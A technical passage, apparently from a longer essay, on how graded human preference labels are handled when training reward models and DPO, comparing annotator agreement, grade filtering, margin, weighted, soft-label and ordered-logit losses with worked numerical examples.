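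When annotators use the grades differently, they agree on which response is better much more often than on how much better it is. If the developer assigns pairs at random, their average grades also differ by more than chance would explain. Weighted kappa combines disagreement about direction with disagreement about grade, so it helps to report separately how often annotators choose the same side and, when they do, how often they choose the same grade.

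One remedy is to have every annotator label a set of calibration items, which are pairs with grades settled in advance. Labeling them before collection starts shows who reads the guidelines differently, and repeating some of them later shows whether anyone's standards have drifted. The set needs borderline pairs, such as the two pancake recipes, because easy pairs won't show where a person separates one grade from the next.

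A developer can also adjust for each annotator, as OpenAI did with its separate confidence thresholds, but this takes many labels per person. More than 6,400 people worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has three to five labels for each of its 40,476 pairs, so each person gave only about 20 to 30 labels on average. With 25 labels, the standard error of an annotator's average grade is about 0.16. That is precise enough to spot someone who calls nearly everything "much better", but not to locate each person's boundaries between grades. For a pool like this, it makes more sense to compare vendors or groups on shared calibration items.

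*Users as Annotators* (2025) instead adjusts for how attentive each user is. Each user compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while casual users may choose at random, so a statistical model can estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices. This would help find people who click without reading, but it would not detect a careful annotator who uses "much better" too freely. It could also underestimate the attentiveness of someone who prefers the weaker model's style.

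### Why annotators disagree

Discarding outliers makes most sense if they are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined this by reading pairs with diverging preferences, in which annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The most common causes were these, and one pair can have several:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
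|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
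| Errors | A mistake that some annotators miss or consider less serious | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and three of them agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58) when they labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset. Even so, most of the disagreements in the datasets seem to reflect what people want from an answer.

The effect of keeping only the three closest labels depends on why annotators disagree. If they disagree about length, the rule keeps the majority's preference and makes it look unanimous. If they disagree because a response contains an error, the rule may discard the label of the only annotator who checked the fact. An annotator who chooses −3 when three others choose 1, 1 and 2 may have been careless or may have noticed a wrong date. Reading the written justifications for a sample of discarded labels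 would show which is more common.

Reward models can score these divided pairs as if annotators had agreed on a winner. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, then measured the gap between its predictions for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it averaged 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie. Training Bradley-Terry models on every individual label made their predictions less extreme, but small gaps still failed to identify divided pairs. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each response identified these pairs better and predicted preferences about as accurately.

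For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA hired specialists, requiring a relevant degree for science, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. This should reduce factual errors, but specialists may still disagree about how long an answer should be. The agreement scores can't show how much hiring specialists helped. After filtering, kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as the 0.896 for general comparisons, which had no such requirements.

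### What is lost with the weaker grades

Developers can also filter by grade. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained only on the top two of its four grades. Dropping "slightly better" would remove about 43% of the 7,118 pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A company with a very large collection can discard that share of its data more easily than a small team can. One clear benefit is that this would remove the ties that annotators settle by choosing the shorter answer under NVIDIA's guidelines.

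Some evidence suggests that reward models learn little from near-ties. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic and used the average reward gap between the two responses to measure preference strength. They divided the training pairs into ten groups by strength and trained a new model on each. Models trained on pairs with a strength near zero were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs, where the original ten models tended to disagree with the human label, did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved the results.

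However, these strengths came from models, and a pair that a person labels "slightly better" may not be one where the models' gap is near zero. The method is also partly circular, because it defines a pair as weak when models trained on the data can't predict its label. The strongest 10% of pairs did not give the highest accuracy, and the researchers found that models trained on them picked up superficial patterns.

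Sun and colleagues ran a simulation in which a separate reward model replaced the annotators. When each training pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the resulting reward models often failed to help select better answers. Like the experiment with groups, this simulation tested training on close pairs alone. Developers usually need to know whether adding close pairs to clear ones helps, and OpenAI's experience with less confident labels for summaries suggests that it can.

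Filtering by grade also distorts the reward gaps, because it removes many of the losses by the usually preferred answer, which keep the gaps small. Suppose, as before, that polite answers beat curt ones in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, for a gap of 0.41. Annotators call 800 of these "slightly better", and the polite answer wins 450 of those and 150 of the other 200. If the developer keeps only the 200 with stronger grades, the gap grows to log(150/50) = 1.10, almost three times as large, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. The gap between correct and incorrect sums would barely change, because correct sums win mostly by strong grades, so politeness would count for more relative to correctness.

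A developer who drops weak or divided pairs should therefore keep the original labels, to train with and without those pairs and compare the results. NVIDIA and the MultiPref team at first published only combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because both groups had kept the individual labels.

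## Putting grades into the loss with hand-set numbers

Each training pair consists of a preferred response, another response and a grade from 1 to 3. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the reward gap between the two responses, and it does not use the grade. Developers have included the grade by assigning each one a number, which they subtract from d, multiply the loss by, or use in place of 1 as the target probability that the preferred response wins. They choose these numbers by hand, and the choice can change which response the reward model ranks first.

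### Subtracting a margin

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, changed the loss for Meta's helpfulness reward model to

−log σ(d − m),

where the margin m depends on the grade. They tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and a second set one third as large. The purpose was to teach the reward model to put responses further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference.

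A margin works like a handicap. If m is 3 and the reward model puts the preferred response 3 ahead, the loss is 0.69, the same as the binary loss for two responses with equal rewards. The push on the gap shifts by the same amount:

push = 1 − σ(d − m).

The push is 0.50 when the gap d equals m and never falls to zero as d grows, so m is not a target for the gap. A "much better" pair with a gap of 5 gets a push of 0.12 with a margin of 3, compared with 0.007 under the binary loss.

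This helps explain why the margin drove the rewards on the test set towards two separate clusters, and why larger margins did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues, who plotted these rewards, warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

The margins also affected a smaller share of the new data as the project went on. Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, sampling responses from newer chat models as they improved. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of strong ones fell. The lowest grade has a margin of 0, so comparisons with that label used the ordinary binary loss.

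### Multiplying the loss

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues put the number outside the logarithm:

−w log σ(d), with push w(1 − σ(d)).

The weight w is simply the grade, so it is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

They defend this choice by comparing losses. When the reward model has a gap of 1 on a "much better" pair, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that the higher loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead training away from the correct ranking. The gradients don't support this worry. The margin loss always pushes the gap in the direction of the label, and at a gap of 1 its gradient has magnitude 0.88, close to the scaled loss's 0.81.

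The two losses differ most when the reward model is badly wrong. At a gap of −3 on a "much better" pair, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1.00 under the margin loss and 2.86 under the scaled loss. No margin can raise this magnitude above 1, but a weight of 3 lets it reach almost 3. Weights therefore concentrate training on strong preferences that the reward model has backwards.

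Wang and colleagues also expect weights to make training more robust to annotation errors, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of "slightly better" and "much better" labels, and 30% of the slight ones and 10% of the strong ones are wrong. Wrong labels make up 20% of the data, but only 15% of the total weight if strong labels get three times the weight of slight ones. Wrong "much better" labels also get three times the weight, so the argument depends on strong labels being considerably more accurate.

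Only the ratios between the weights matter much in practice. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every weight by the same constant changes almost nothing. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 train almost the same model as weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying margins by a constant does change training, so Meta's two sets of margins give different losses.

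### Replacing the win with a probability

Apple used a soft-label loss in its 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Each grade has a target probability p, and the loss counts the label as a win with weight p and a defeat with weight 1 − p:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The first term pushes the gap up with strength p(1 − σ(d)), and the second pushes it down with strength (1 − p)σ(d). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

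push = p − σ(d).

This push is zero when σ(d) equals p and negative when σ(d) exceeds p, which brings the gap back down. The loss therefore has a finite target gap of log(p/(1 − p)), the logit of p.

| Apple's grade | Target probability p | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

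Although the probabilities are evenly spaced, the gap grows by 1.21 from "better" to "significantly better", almost twice as much as from "slightly better" to "better". The highest gap is also sensitive to small changes in p, and would rise to 4.60 if the target were 0.99 instead of 0.95.

Soft labels also handle ties naturally, because a target of 0.5 counts a tie as half a win for each response. A margin of 0 still treats an "unsure" label as a full win for one response, and a weight of 0 discards the pair.

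Soft labels can also be made without grades. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines them as estimates of the true probability that people prefer one response, and averaging several binary labels is one way to get such an estimate. If 7 of 10 annotators prefer A, the soft label is 0.7. The soft-label loss then equals the average of the ten binary losses, so using the soft label adds no new assumption.

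A target based on a grade is different because it adds to disagreement already in the data. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A, and everyone on both sides says "slightly better". With many binary labels, the fitted gap would be 1.10. With Apple's soft labels, three quarters of the labels have a target of 0.75 for A and one quarter have a target of 0.25. The average is 0.625, and the fitted gap falls to 0.51 because the loss counts the same uncertainty twice. Combining several annotators' labels before training reduces the problem, since fewer pairs then favour the less popular response.

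Apple added a second term to the loss that uses ratings of individual responses. Graders rated each response for instruction following, truthfulness, harmlessness and verbosity, each on a three-value scale. The network has four extra outputs, trained to predict these ratings from the same internal state that produces the reward. The idea is that a network that can detect false or long-winded answers has better features for predicting preferences. The ratings don't set the reward directly, so they leave the target gaps unchanged.

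A later report by Apple (2025) describes a similar combination of a preference loss and single-response ratings, but gives no target probabilities. Graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the report's preference data. If two graders judged each pair and every pair were equally contentious, disagreement on 25% of pairs would mean that about 85% of people preferred the same response in each pair. That is within the range of the 2024 targets, but checking the individual targets would require agreement rates for each grade.

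### How hard each loss pushes

The table shows the pushes when the reward model already scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other. The margins and weights are both 1, 2 and 3, and the soft-label targets are the three highest of Apple's targets.

| Loss | Slightly better (1) | Better (2) | Much better (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
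| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The soft-label loss pushes the "slightly better" pair only weakly, because the pair's gap is already close to its target of 1.10. It pushes the "much better" pair with a strength of 0.22, eleven or twelve times as hard. Under the scaled loss this ratio is 3 whatever the current gap, and under the margin loss it is less than 2 here.

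A single gap gives an incomplete picture, so it helps to follow one grade across several. These are the pushes on a "much better" pair:

| Current gap d | Binary | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The scaled loss trains the reward model mostly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The margin loss also keeps widening the score gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, though it might be more useful to focus on other pairs.

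The most important difference between the losses is how they handle a weak grade on a large gap. If an annotator labels a pair with a gap of 6 "slightly better", the binary, margin and scaled losses all push the gap slightly higher, because they treat the label as a win. Only the soft-label loss can use the label as evidence against a large gap, and it pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.25.

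*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang et al.) combines soft labels with an adaptive margin, because soft labels alone did not help the reward model tell similar responses apart. If both terms of the soft-label loss subtract a margin m from the reward gap, the target gap becomes m + log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.75, a margin of 1 raises the target from 1.10 to 2.10.

### One pair with three labels

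Suppose one annotator says A is much better than B, and two others say B is slightly better than A. The filters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would drop this pair because its labels span 4 points, but a developer who trains on every individual label would keep it. The same arithmetic applies to three separate pairs that the network can't distinguish.

Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The fitted gap is the value of d at which the push towards A equals the total push towards B.

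- With binary labels, the condition is 1 − σ(d) = 2σ(d). This gives σ(d) = 1/3 and a gap of log(1/2) = −0.69.
- With margins, it is 1 − σ(d − 3) = 2σ(d + 1). Solving this numerically gives −1.03.
- With weights, it is 3(1 − σ(d)) = 2σ(d). This gives σ(d) = 3/5 and a gap of log(3/2) = 0.41.
- With soft labels, σ(d) is the average target for A. The two labels for B each give A a target of 0.25, so the average is (0.95 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.483 and the gap is −0.07.

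The same three labels thus put A ahead under one loss, almost level under another and well behind under the other two. If the labels together push towards B when the rewards are equal (d = 0), the fitted gap favours B, and likewise for A. One strong label for A outweighs two slight labels for B only if it pushes more than twice as hard as a slight label.

| Loss | Push at d = 0, slightly better | Push at d = 0, much better | Ratio | Fitted gap for A | Predicted chance that A wins |
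|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | −1.03 | 26% |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | −0.07 | 48% |

No choice of zero or positive margins can put A ahead. With such margins, every label's push at d = 0 is between 0.5 and 1, so no label can push more than twice as hard as another. Two labels of any grade for one side therefore always outweigh a single "much better" for the other.

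These margins leave A even further behind than binary labels do, although the strongest label favours A. The gradient from that label is already 0.98 in size, close to its maximum of 1. The two labels for B need only 0.49 each to balance it, which they reach when B is ahead by about 1, their own margin. Meta's smaller margins, 1 and 1/3 for these two grades, give a gap of −0.66, slightly better for A than the binary result, so whether margins help or hurt A depends on their size.

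The soft-label result is so close to zero that a small change in a target could reverse it. If the target for "slightly better" were 0.70 instead of 0.75, the fitted gap would be +0.07 and A would lead.

Whether A or B should get the higher reward depends on what the reward should measure. If it should predict which response the next annotator will choose, B should be ahead, because two of the three annotators chose it. If it should measure how much people gain or lose in total, A may deserve to be ahead, but only if one "much better" is worth more than two "slightly better" labels, and using these weights means assuming it is worth three.

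### Counting a strong win three times

Multiplying −log σ(d) by 3 gives the same total loss as putting three copies of the comparison in the dataset, and Wang and colleagues describe their loss as repeated sampling in this sense. Training is not quite identical, because a weight makes one larger contribution to a single step, while separate copies can fall in different steps and expose the network to the same text three times. That could cause the same overfitting as extra passes over the data.

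The same choice arises when people rank language models by their wins. Arena Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. Suppose a system on a benchmark of this kind wins 60 of 100 comparisons, all of them slightly, and loses 40, of which 20 are "much better" verdicts for its opponent. If the ranking counts each "much better" verdict three times, the system has 60 wins and 80 losses, and its win rate falls from 60% to 43%. The weighted rate no longer measures how often the system's answers are better, because it gives extra weight to its worst losses.

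Copies do not add evidence, however. If someone enters each of 100 comparisons three times and the software treats them as 300 independent results, the standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7. Resampling the original comparisons, keeping all copies of each one together, avoids this mistake.

### Pairs with the same win rate

Because weighting a comparison is equivalent to counting it repeatedly, weights don't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection that a spelling mistake can get the same gap as dangerous medical advice, even though grades seem to offer a remedy.

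Suppose annotators choose the better response in 95% of comparisons of each kind. They always grade the spelling pairs "slightly better" and the medical pairs "much better", including the 5% where they choose the worse response. A network that can distinguish the two kinds, with enough data and training, would settle near these gaps:

| Loss | Spelling mistake | Medical error | Medical gap divided by spelling gap |
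|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 3.90 | 5.89 | 1.5 |
| Scaled | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.0 |
| Soft label | 0.97 | 2.25 | 2.3 |

The weight of 3 multiplies wins and upsets alike, so it cancels out, just as tripling every comparison leaves a 95% win rate at 95%. Weights change the balance only where annotators give different grades to opposite choices, as in the three-label example, or where the network can't fit every kind of pair well at once. Training usually stops after one pass, before the gaps have settled, so the larger updates may still leave the medical pairs with a larger gap. How much larger depends on the learning rate and the amount of data as well as the weights.

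Margins and soft labels separate the two kinds. When upsets are rare, a margin widens the gap learned from binary labels by roughly the size of the margin. Soft labels shrink both gaps, but the spelling gap far more.

The ratios between the gaps determine how RLHF trades off improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. With the soft-label gaps in the table, avoiding one dangerous medical error earns as much reward as avoiding about 2.3 spelling mistakes. Almost anyone would want that ratio to be much higher. A three-level scale can record that the medical error is worse, but the hand-set numbers determine how much worse the reward model learns to score it, and the published numbers keep the difference small.

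### Where the numbers come from

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise all three losses because none is based on a model of how people assign grades. The problem is clearest in the margin loss. If σ(d − m) were the probability of a grade, then at a gap of 3 an annotator would say "slightly better" with probability 88%, "better" with probability 73% and "much better" with probability 50%, which add up to 211%. The loss can still be useful for training, but it doesn't predict which grade an annotator will give.

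Their second complaint is that developers have to tune numbers with no clear interpretation, and retune them whenever the levels change. This seems fair for margins but less so for soft labels. A soft-label target represents the share of people who would agree with the label, so a developer can compare it with the measured agreement for each grade. If only 65% agree with the "slightly better" labels, a target of 0.75 is too high for predicting what the next annotator would choose. Because of the double counting described above, even a measured target can leave the gaps too small, so checking the trained model's probabilities against fresh votes is also useful.

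Weights can also be read as an exchange rate between grades. A developer could ask users how many slightly worse answers they would accept to avoid one much worse answer. Few would say exactly three, which is just the dataset's code for "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data instead.

### Versions for direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, the reward is a function of the language model's own probabilities, as *RewardBench* (2024) explains. For a response y, this implicit reward is

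β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The gap d is again the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowered that of the other by 6. The gap d is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, so the pushes for d = 1 in the earlier table apply. The gradient with respect to each log-probability is the push times β, so its size for a "much better" label is 0.088 with margins, 0.081 with weights and 0.022 with soft labels.

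The formulas carry over with this new d:

| Version | Loss | Finite target gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or offset DPO | −log σ(d − m) | No |
| Scaled DPO | −w log σ(d) | No |
| Soft-label DPO | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | Yes, log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Geometric averaging | −log σ((2p − 1)d) | No |

Wang and colleagues trained models on *HelpSteer2-Preference* with margin and scaled versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) uses soft labels, with a higher target when the difference in quality is larger.

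Geometric averaging also starts from a soft label p, the target probability that response A is preferred to response B. It replaces the preferred response's probability, π(A), with the weighted geometric mean π(A)^p × π(B)^(1 − p), and replaces π(B) with the same expression with the exponents swapped. This multiplies the difference between the two log probabilities by 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 0.95 and 0.5 when p is 0.75.

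At d = 0, geometric averaging gives the same pushes as the ordinary soft-label loss, 0.25 for "slightly better" and 0.45 for "much better". At d = 1, it still pushes a "slightly better" pair with a strength of 0.19, while the soft-label loss pushes with only 0.02. A tie, labeled 0.5, makes the geometric loss constant, so the pair has no effect, whereas the soft-label loss would pull the two implicit rewards together.

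The choice of β can matter as much as the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.001, and the smaller value worked better for both the margin and the scaled version. If the loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response, as standard DPO does, then at β = 0.001 a gap of 3 requires a total log-probability change of 3,000. Over a response of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 7.5 per token, which changes each token's probability by a factor of about 1,800. Realistic training produces far smaller changes, so d remains close to zero.

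When the reward gap is near zero, all four versions reduce to fixed weights on the comparisons. A "much better" label gets 1.3 times the weight of a "slightly better" one with margins, 3 times with weights, and 1.8 times with either soft-label method. If the gap stays near zero throughout training, margin DPO hardly differs from ordinary DPO, and the soft-label target has no practical effect because training never reaches it. At β = 0.1, the target for a "much better" pair corresponds to a total change in log-probability of about 29, which training can reach. A developer who wants soft labels to limit the gap in DPO therefore has to choose β and the target probabilities together.

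## Fitting grades as ordered outcomes

Margins, weights and soft labels all add numbers chosen by a developer to a loss function designed for win-or-lose outcomes. For graded answers, statisticians usually model the probability of every possible label and choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This estimates the distances between the grades from the data, along with the rewards.

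### From a reward gap to six labels

The usual choice is the ordered logit model. In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator perceives the gap d + ε, where ε is logistic noise, and picks A if this gap is above 0. The ordered logit model adds more thresholds, and the label depends on where the perceived gap falls among them.

For a forced choice with three grades, suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1, 0, 1 and 2.5. The chance that d + ε exceeds a threshold t is σ(d − t), so the chance that it falls between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b is

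P = σ(d − a) − σ(d − b).

With a reward gap of 0.8 in favour of A, the six labels have these probabilities:

| Label | Perceived gap | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 2.5 | σ(−1.7) | 0.15 |
| A better | 1 to 2.5 | σ(−0.2) − σ(−1.7) | 0.30 |
| A slightly better | 0 to 1 | σ(0.8) − σ(−0.2) | 0.24 |
| B slightly better | −1 to 0 | σ(1.8) − σ(0.8) | 0.17 |
| B better | −2.5 to −1 | σ(3.3) − σ(1.8) | 0.11 |
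| B much better | Below −2.5 | 1 − σ(3.3) | 0.04 |

The first three probabilities add up to σ(0.8) = 0.69, because the other terms cancel. As long as one threshold is at 0, the model gives the same win probability as Bradley-Terry for any gap and any outer thresholds, and it also predicts the grade. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) gives formulas for the same model with four labels, where the probabilities of the two winning labels also add up to the Bradley-Terry probability.

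Under the model, the share of "much better" among labels that favour A rises from 15% when d is 0 to 65% when d is 3. In their proof that grades only add noise, Xu and colleagues assumed that this share stays constant. A developer could test which assumption is closer to the truth by having many people judge the same pairs and checking whether the winning side gets stronger grades in pairs with more lopsided votes.

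### How each grade moves the gap

The loss for a comparison is −log P, where P is the probability of the label that the annotator chose. The derivative of P with respect to d is P(1 − σ(d − a) − σ(d − b)), and dividing by P leaves

push = 1 − σ(d − a) − σ(d − b).

The push is zero when d lies halfway between the two thresholds, so the target gap here is 0.5 for "slightly better" and 1.75 for "better". "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its push is 1 − σ(d − 2.5), the same as in a margin loss with a margin of 2.5. The ordered logit model thus treats the top grade as Llama 2's loss did, but the lower grades can also push a gap down when it is above its target.

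| Current gap d | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 1 | −0.23 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.83 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 | −0.98 | −0.91 | 0.08 |

The ordered logit loss pushes gaps down much more strongly than a soft-label loss does. If an annotator labels a pair with a gap of 6 "slightly better", the ordered logit loss pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.25 for Apple's soft label.

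In the earlier example with one "A much better" and two "B slightly better" labels, these thresholds give a fitted gap of about +0.50. The model predicts that A would win 62% of further comparisons, although B won two of the three so far. Any symmetric thresholds with one at 0 would also put A ahead, which no choice of non-negative margins could do. Suppose τ₁ is the threshold between "slightly better" and "better", and τ₂ is the one between "better" and "much better". At d = 0, the "much better" label contributes σ(τ₂) to the log-likelihood gradient in A's favor, and each "slightly better" label contributes σ(τ₁) − 0.5 in B's favor. The two "slightly better" labels together contribute 2σ(τ₁) − 1, which is less than σ(τ₁) and therefore less than σ(τ₂).

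The model also shows which comparisons gain the most from a grade. Han and colleagues derive standard errors for a large family of comparison models, using the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a comparison determines the gap. Twice the information is worth twice as many comparisons. With the thresholds above, it works out as follows:

| Reward gap | Direction only | Direction and grade | Ratio |
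|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.5 |

For two equally good responses, a graded comparison gives only about as much information as 1.3 binary ones. Even if annotators could report the perceived gap as an exact number, the information would reach only 0.33. When one response is clearly better, the grade adds far more, because nearly everyone picks that response and another binary vote gives little information about the size of the gap. These figures are close to a best case because they assume that the model is correct and the thresholds are known.

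### Models for ties and ordered answers

Statisticians first added thresholds to the Bradley-Terry model to deal with ties. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, traces this work to Glenn and David's 1960 model, which uses normal noise, and Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, which uses logistic noise. Rao and Kupper's model is the ordered logit model with three labels and two thresholds, one on each side of 0. An annotator declares a tie when the perceived difference between the two items falls between the thresholds.

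Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. In his model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of the probability that A wins times the probability that B wins. Suppose that both models give two equal responses a one-in-three chance of a tie. With a reward gap of 0.8, they predict:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper | 53% | 29% | 18% | 74% |
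| Davidson | 47% | 32% | 21% | 69% |

The last column shows the effect of discarding ties before training. In Davidson's model, the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the fitted gap is still 0.8. In Rao and Kupper's model, the fitted gap grows to 1.05, because discarding ties removes close calls, and B won a larger share of those than of the remaining comparisons. NVIDIA's practice of dropping averages that round to 0 could inflate gaps in the same way.

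Gerhard Tutz extended the Bradley-Terry model to ordered responses in 1986, and Alan Agresti showed in 1992 how to adapt two general models for ordered data to graded comparisons. The first was the threshold model, which statisticians call a cumulative link model. Cattelan notes that if the model treats both items alike, its thresholds must be symmetric around 0, and with an even number of labels the middle threshold must be 0. The thresholds in the six-label example meet both conditions.

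A best-of-three tennis match is a forced choice of this kind. It ends 2–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–2, which gives both a winner and a grade. Han and colleagues fitted the four-label model to men's matches from 1968 to 2016. They estimated a strength of 3.24 for Novak Djokovic and 2.87 for Andy Murray, which gives Djokovic about a 59% chance of winning. The confidence interval for the difference included zero, so the match scores did not establish which player was stronger.

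Agresti's second proposal, the adjacent-categories model, compares each label with the next one on the scale. Moving one step towards A changes the log odds by a constant for that step plus the reward gap:

log(P(next label towards A) / P(this label)) = c + d.

With two labels this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with three it is Davidson's model, apart from the unit of d. Cattelan repeats Agresti's argument that the results are easier to interpret, because each odds ratio compares two particular labels rather than two groups of labels.

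This model is convenient, but it treats every step between labels as equal, which is a drawback for graded preferences. A label's push on d is its position on the scale minus the model's expected position. On the six-label scale, "much better" lies two and a half steps from the centre and "slightly better" half a step. At d = 0, the expected position is the centre, so the push from one "much better" is five times that from one "slightly better", however often annotators use each grade. In the ordered logit model, this ratio depends on the thresholds and is 4.0 in the example. The ordered logit model is therefore the better choice for a developer who doubts that the grades are evenly spaced.

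### Learning thresholds alongside the rewards

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered logit model to reward models, training the thresholds as a few extra parameters together with the network. Their main loss, which they call the negative log-likelihood loss, is the −log P above.

Their version includes ties, scored 0, and three grades on each side of 0. It has three thresholds on each side and none at 0. They report 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs for HelpSteer2. These add up to 9,125, the number listed for that dataset before NVIDIA removed the zeros, so they seem to have trained on the ties. These ties come from averaging several labels, not from annotators who chose a tie.

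If a dataset has no ties, an interval for ties only takes probability away from labels that do occur, so training keeps narrowing it towards zero width. It is simpler to fix one threshold at 0 from the start, which leaves two thresholds to learn for three symmetric grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test the all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro proposed in 2005 for ordered ratings. It turns each label into several yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold. With the five thresholds of the forced-choice example, "A slightly better" means that the gap should be above −2.5, −1 and 0 and below 1 and 2.5. The total loss is the sum of an ordinary logistic loss for each question. A gap on the wrong side of several thresholds therefore produces a larger loss than one just past a single threshold.

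The all-threshold loss doesn't assign probabilities to the labels. Its push is the number of thresholds below the label minus the sum of σ(d − t) over all thresholds t. At d = 0 the pushes for the three grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the same ratios as in the adjacent-categories model. The fitted gap for the example with three labels is +0.64, compared with +0.50 under the likelihood.

The indices in this loss need checking before implementation. As printed, the formula pushes the gap for a label of +1 into the interval between the two innermost thresholds, which the paper's own probability model assigns to ties. For positive labels, the gap should also exceed the threshold with the same number as the label.

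**Symmetric and free thresholds.** The symmetric version uses the same thresholds for both responses, and the free version learns all six separately. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if annotators treat a gap in favour of A as they treat an equal gap in favour of B. The older models built in this condition.

They suggest that real thresholds may be lopsided because people are more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism, or the reverse. This explanation is hard to apply to comparisons, because "Response 1 is much better" both praises one response and criticises the other. Response order is a more plausible cause, since NVIDIA's annotators favoured the second response. Shifting all the thresholds by a single number would account for this, much as Agresti added a home advantage to the Bradley-Terry model for baseball. The version with free thresholds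 uses three extra parameters to account for the same effect and is more likely to fit noise.

### Why the thresholds can grow without limit

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the number grows. For example, with a reward gap of 0.5 and thresholds of 0 and 1, the label "slightly better" has a probability of 24%. Multiplying by 10 gives a gap of 5 and thresholds of 0 and 10, which raises the probability to 99%.

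Bradley-Terry estimates become infinite for a similar reason when the data contain no upsets. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (Han, Xu and Chen, 2020) shows that a condition like Ford's also guarantees finite estimates in a wide range of models, including Davidson's. This guarantee does not extend to reward model data, because averaging leaves one label per pair and a large network can memorise many of these labels.

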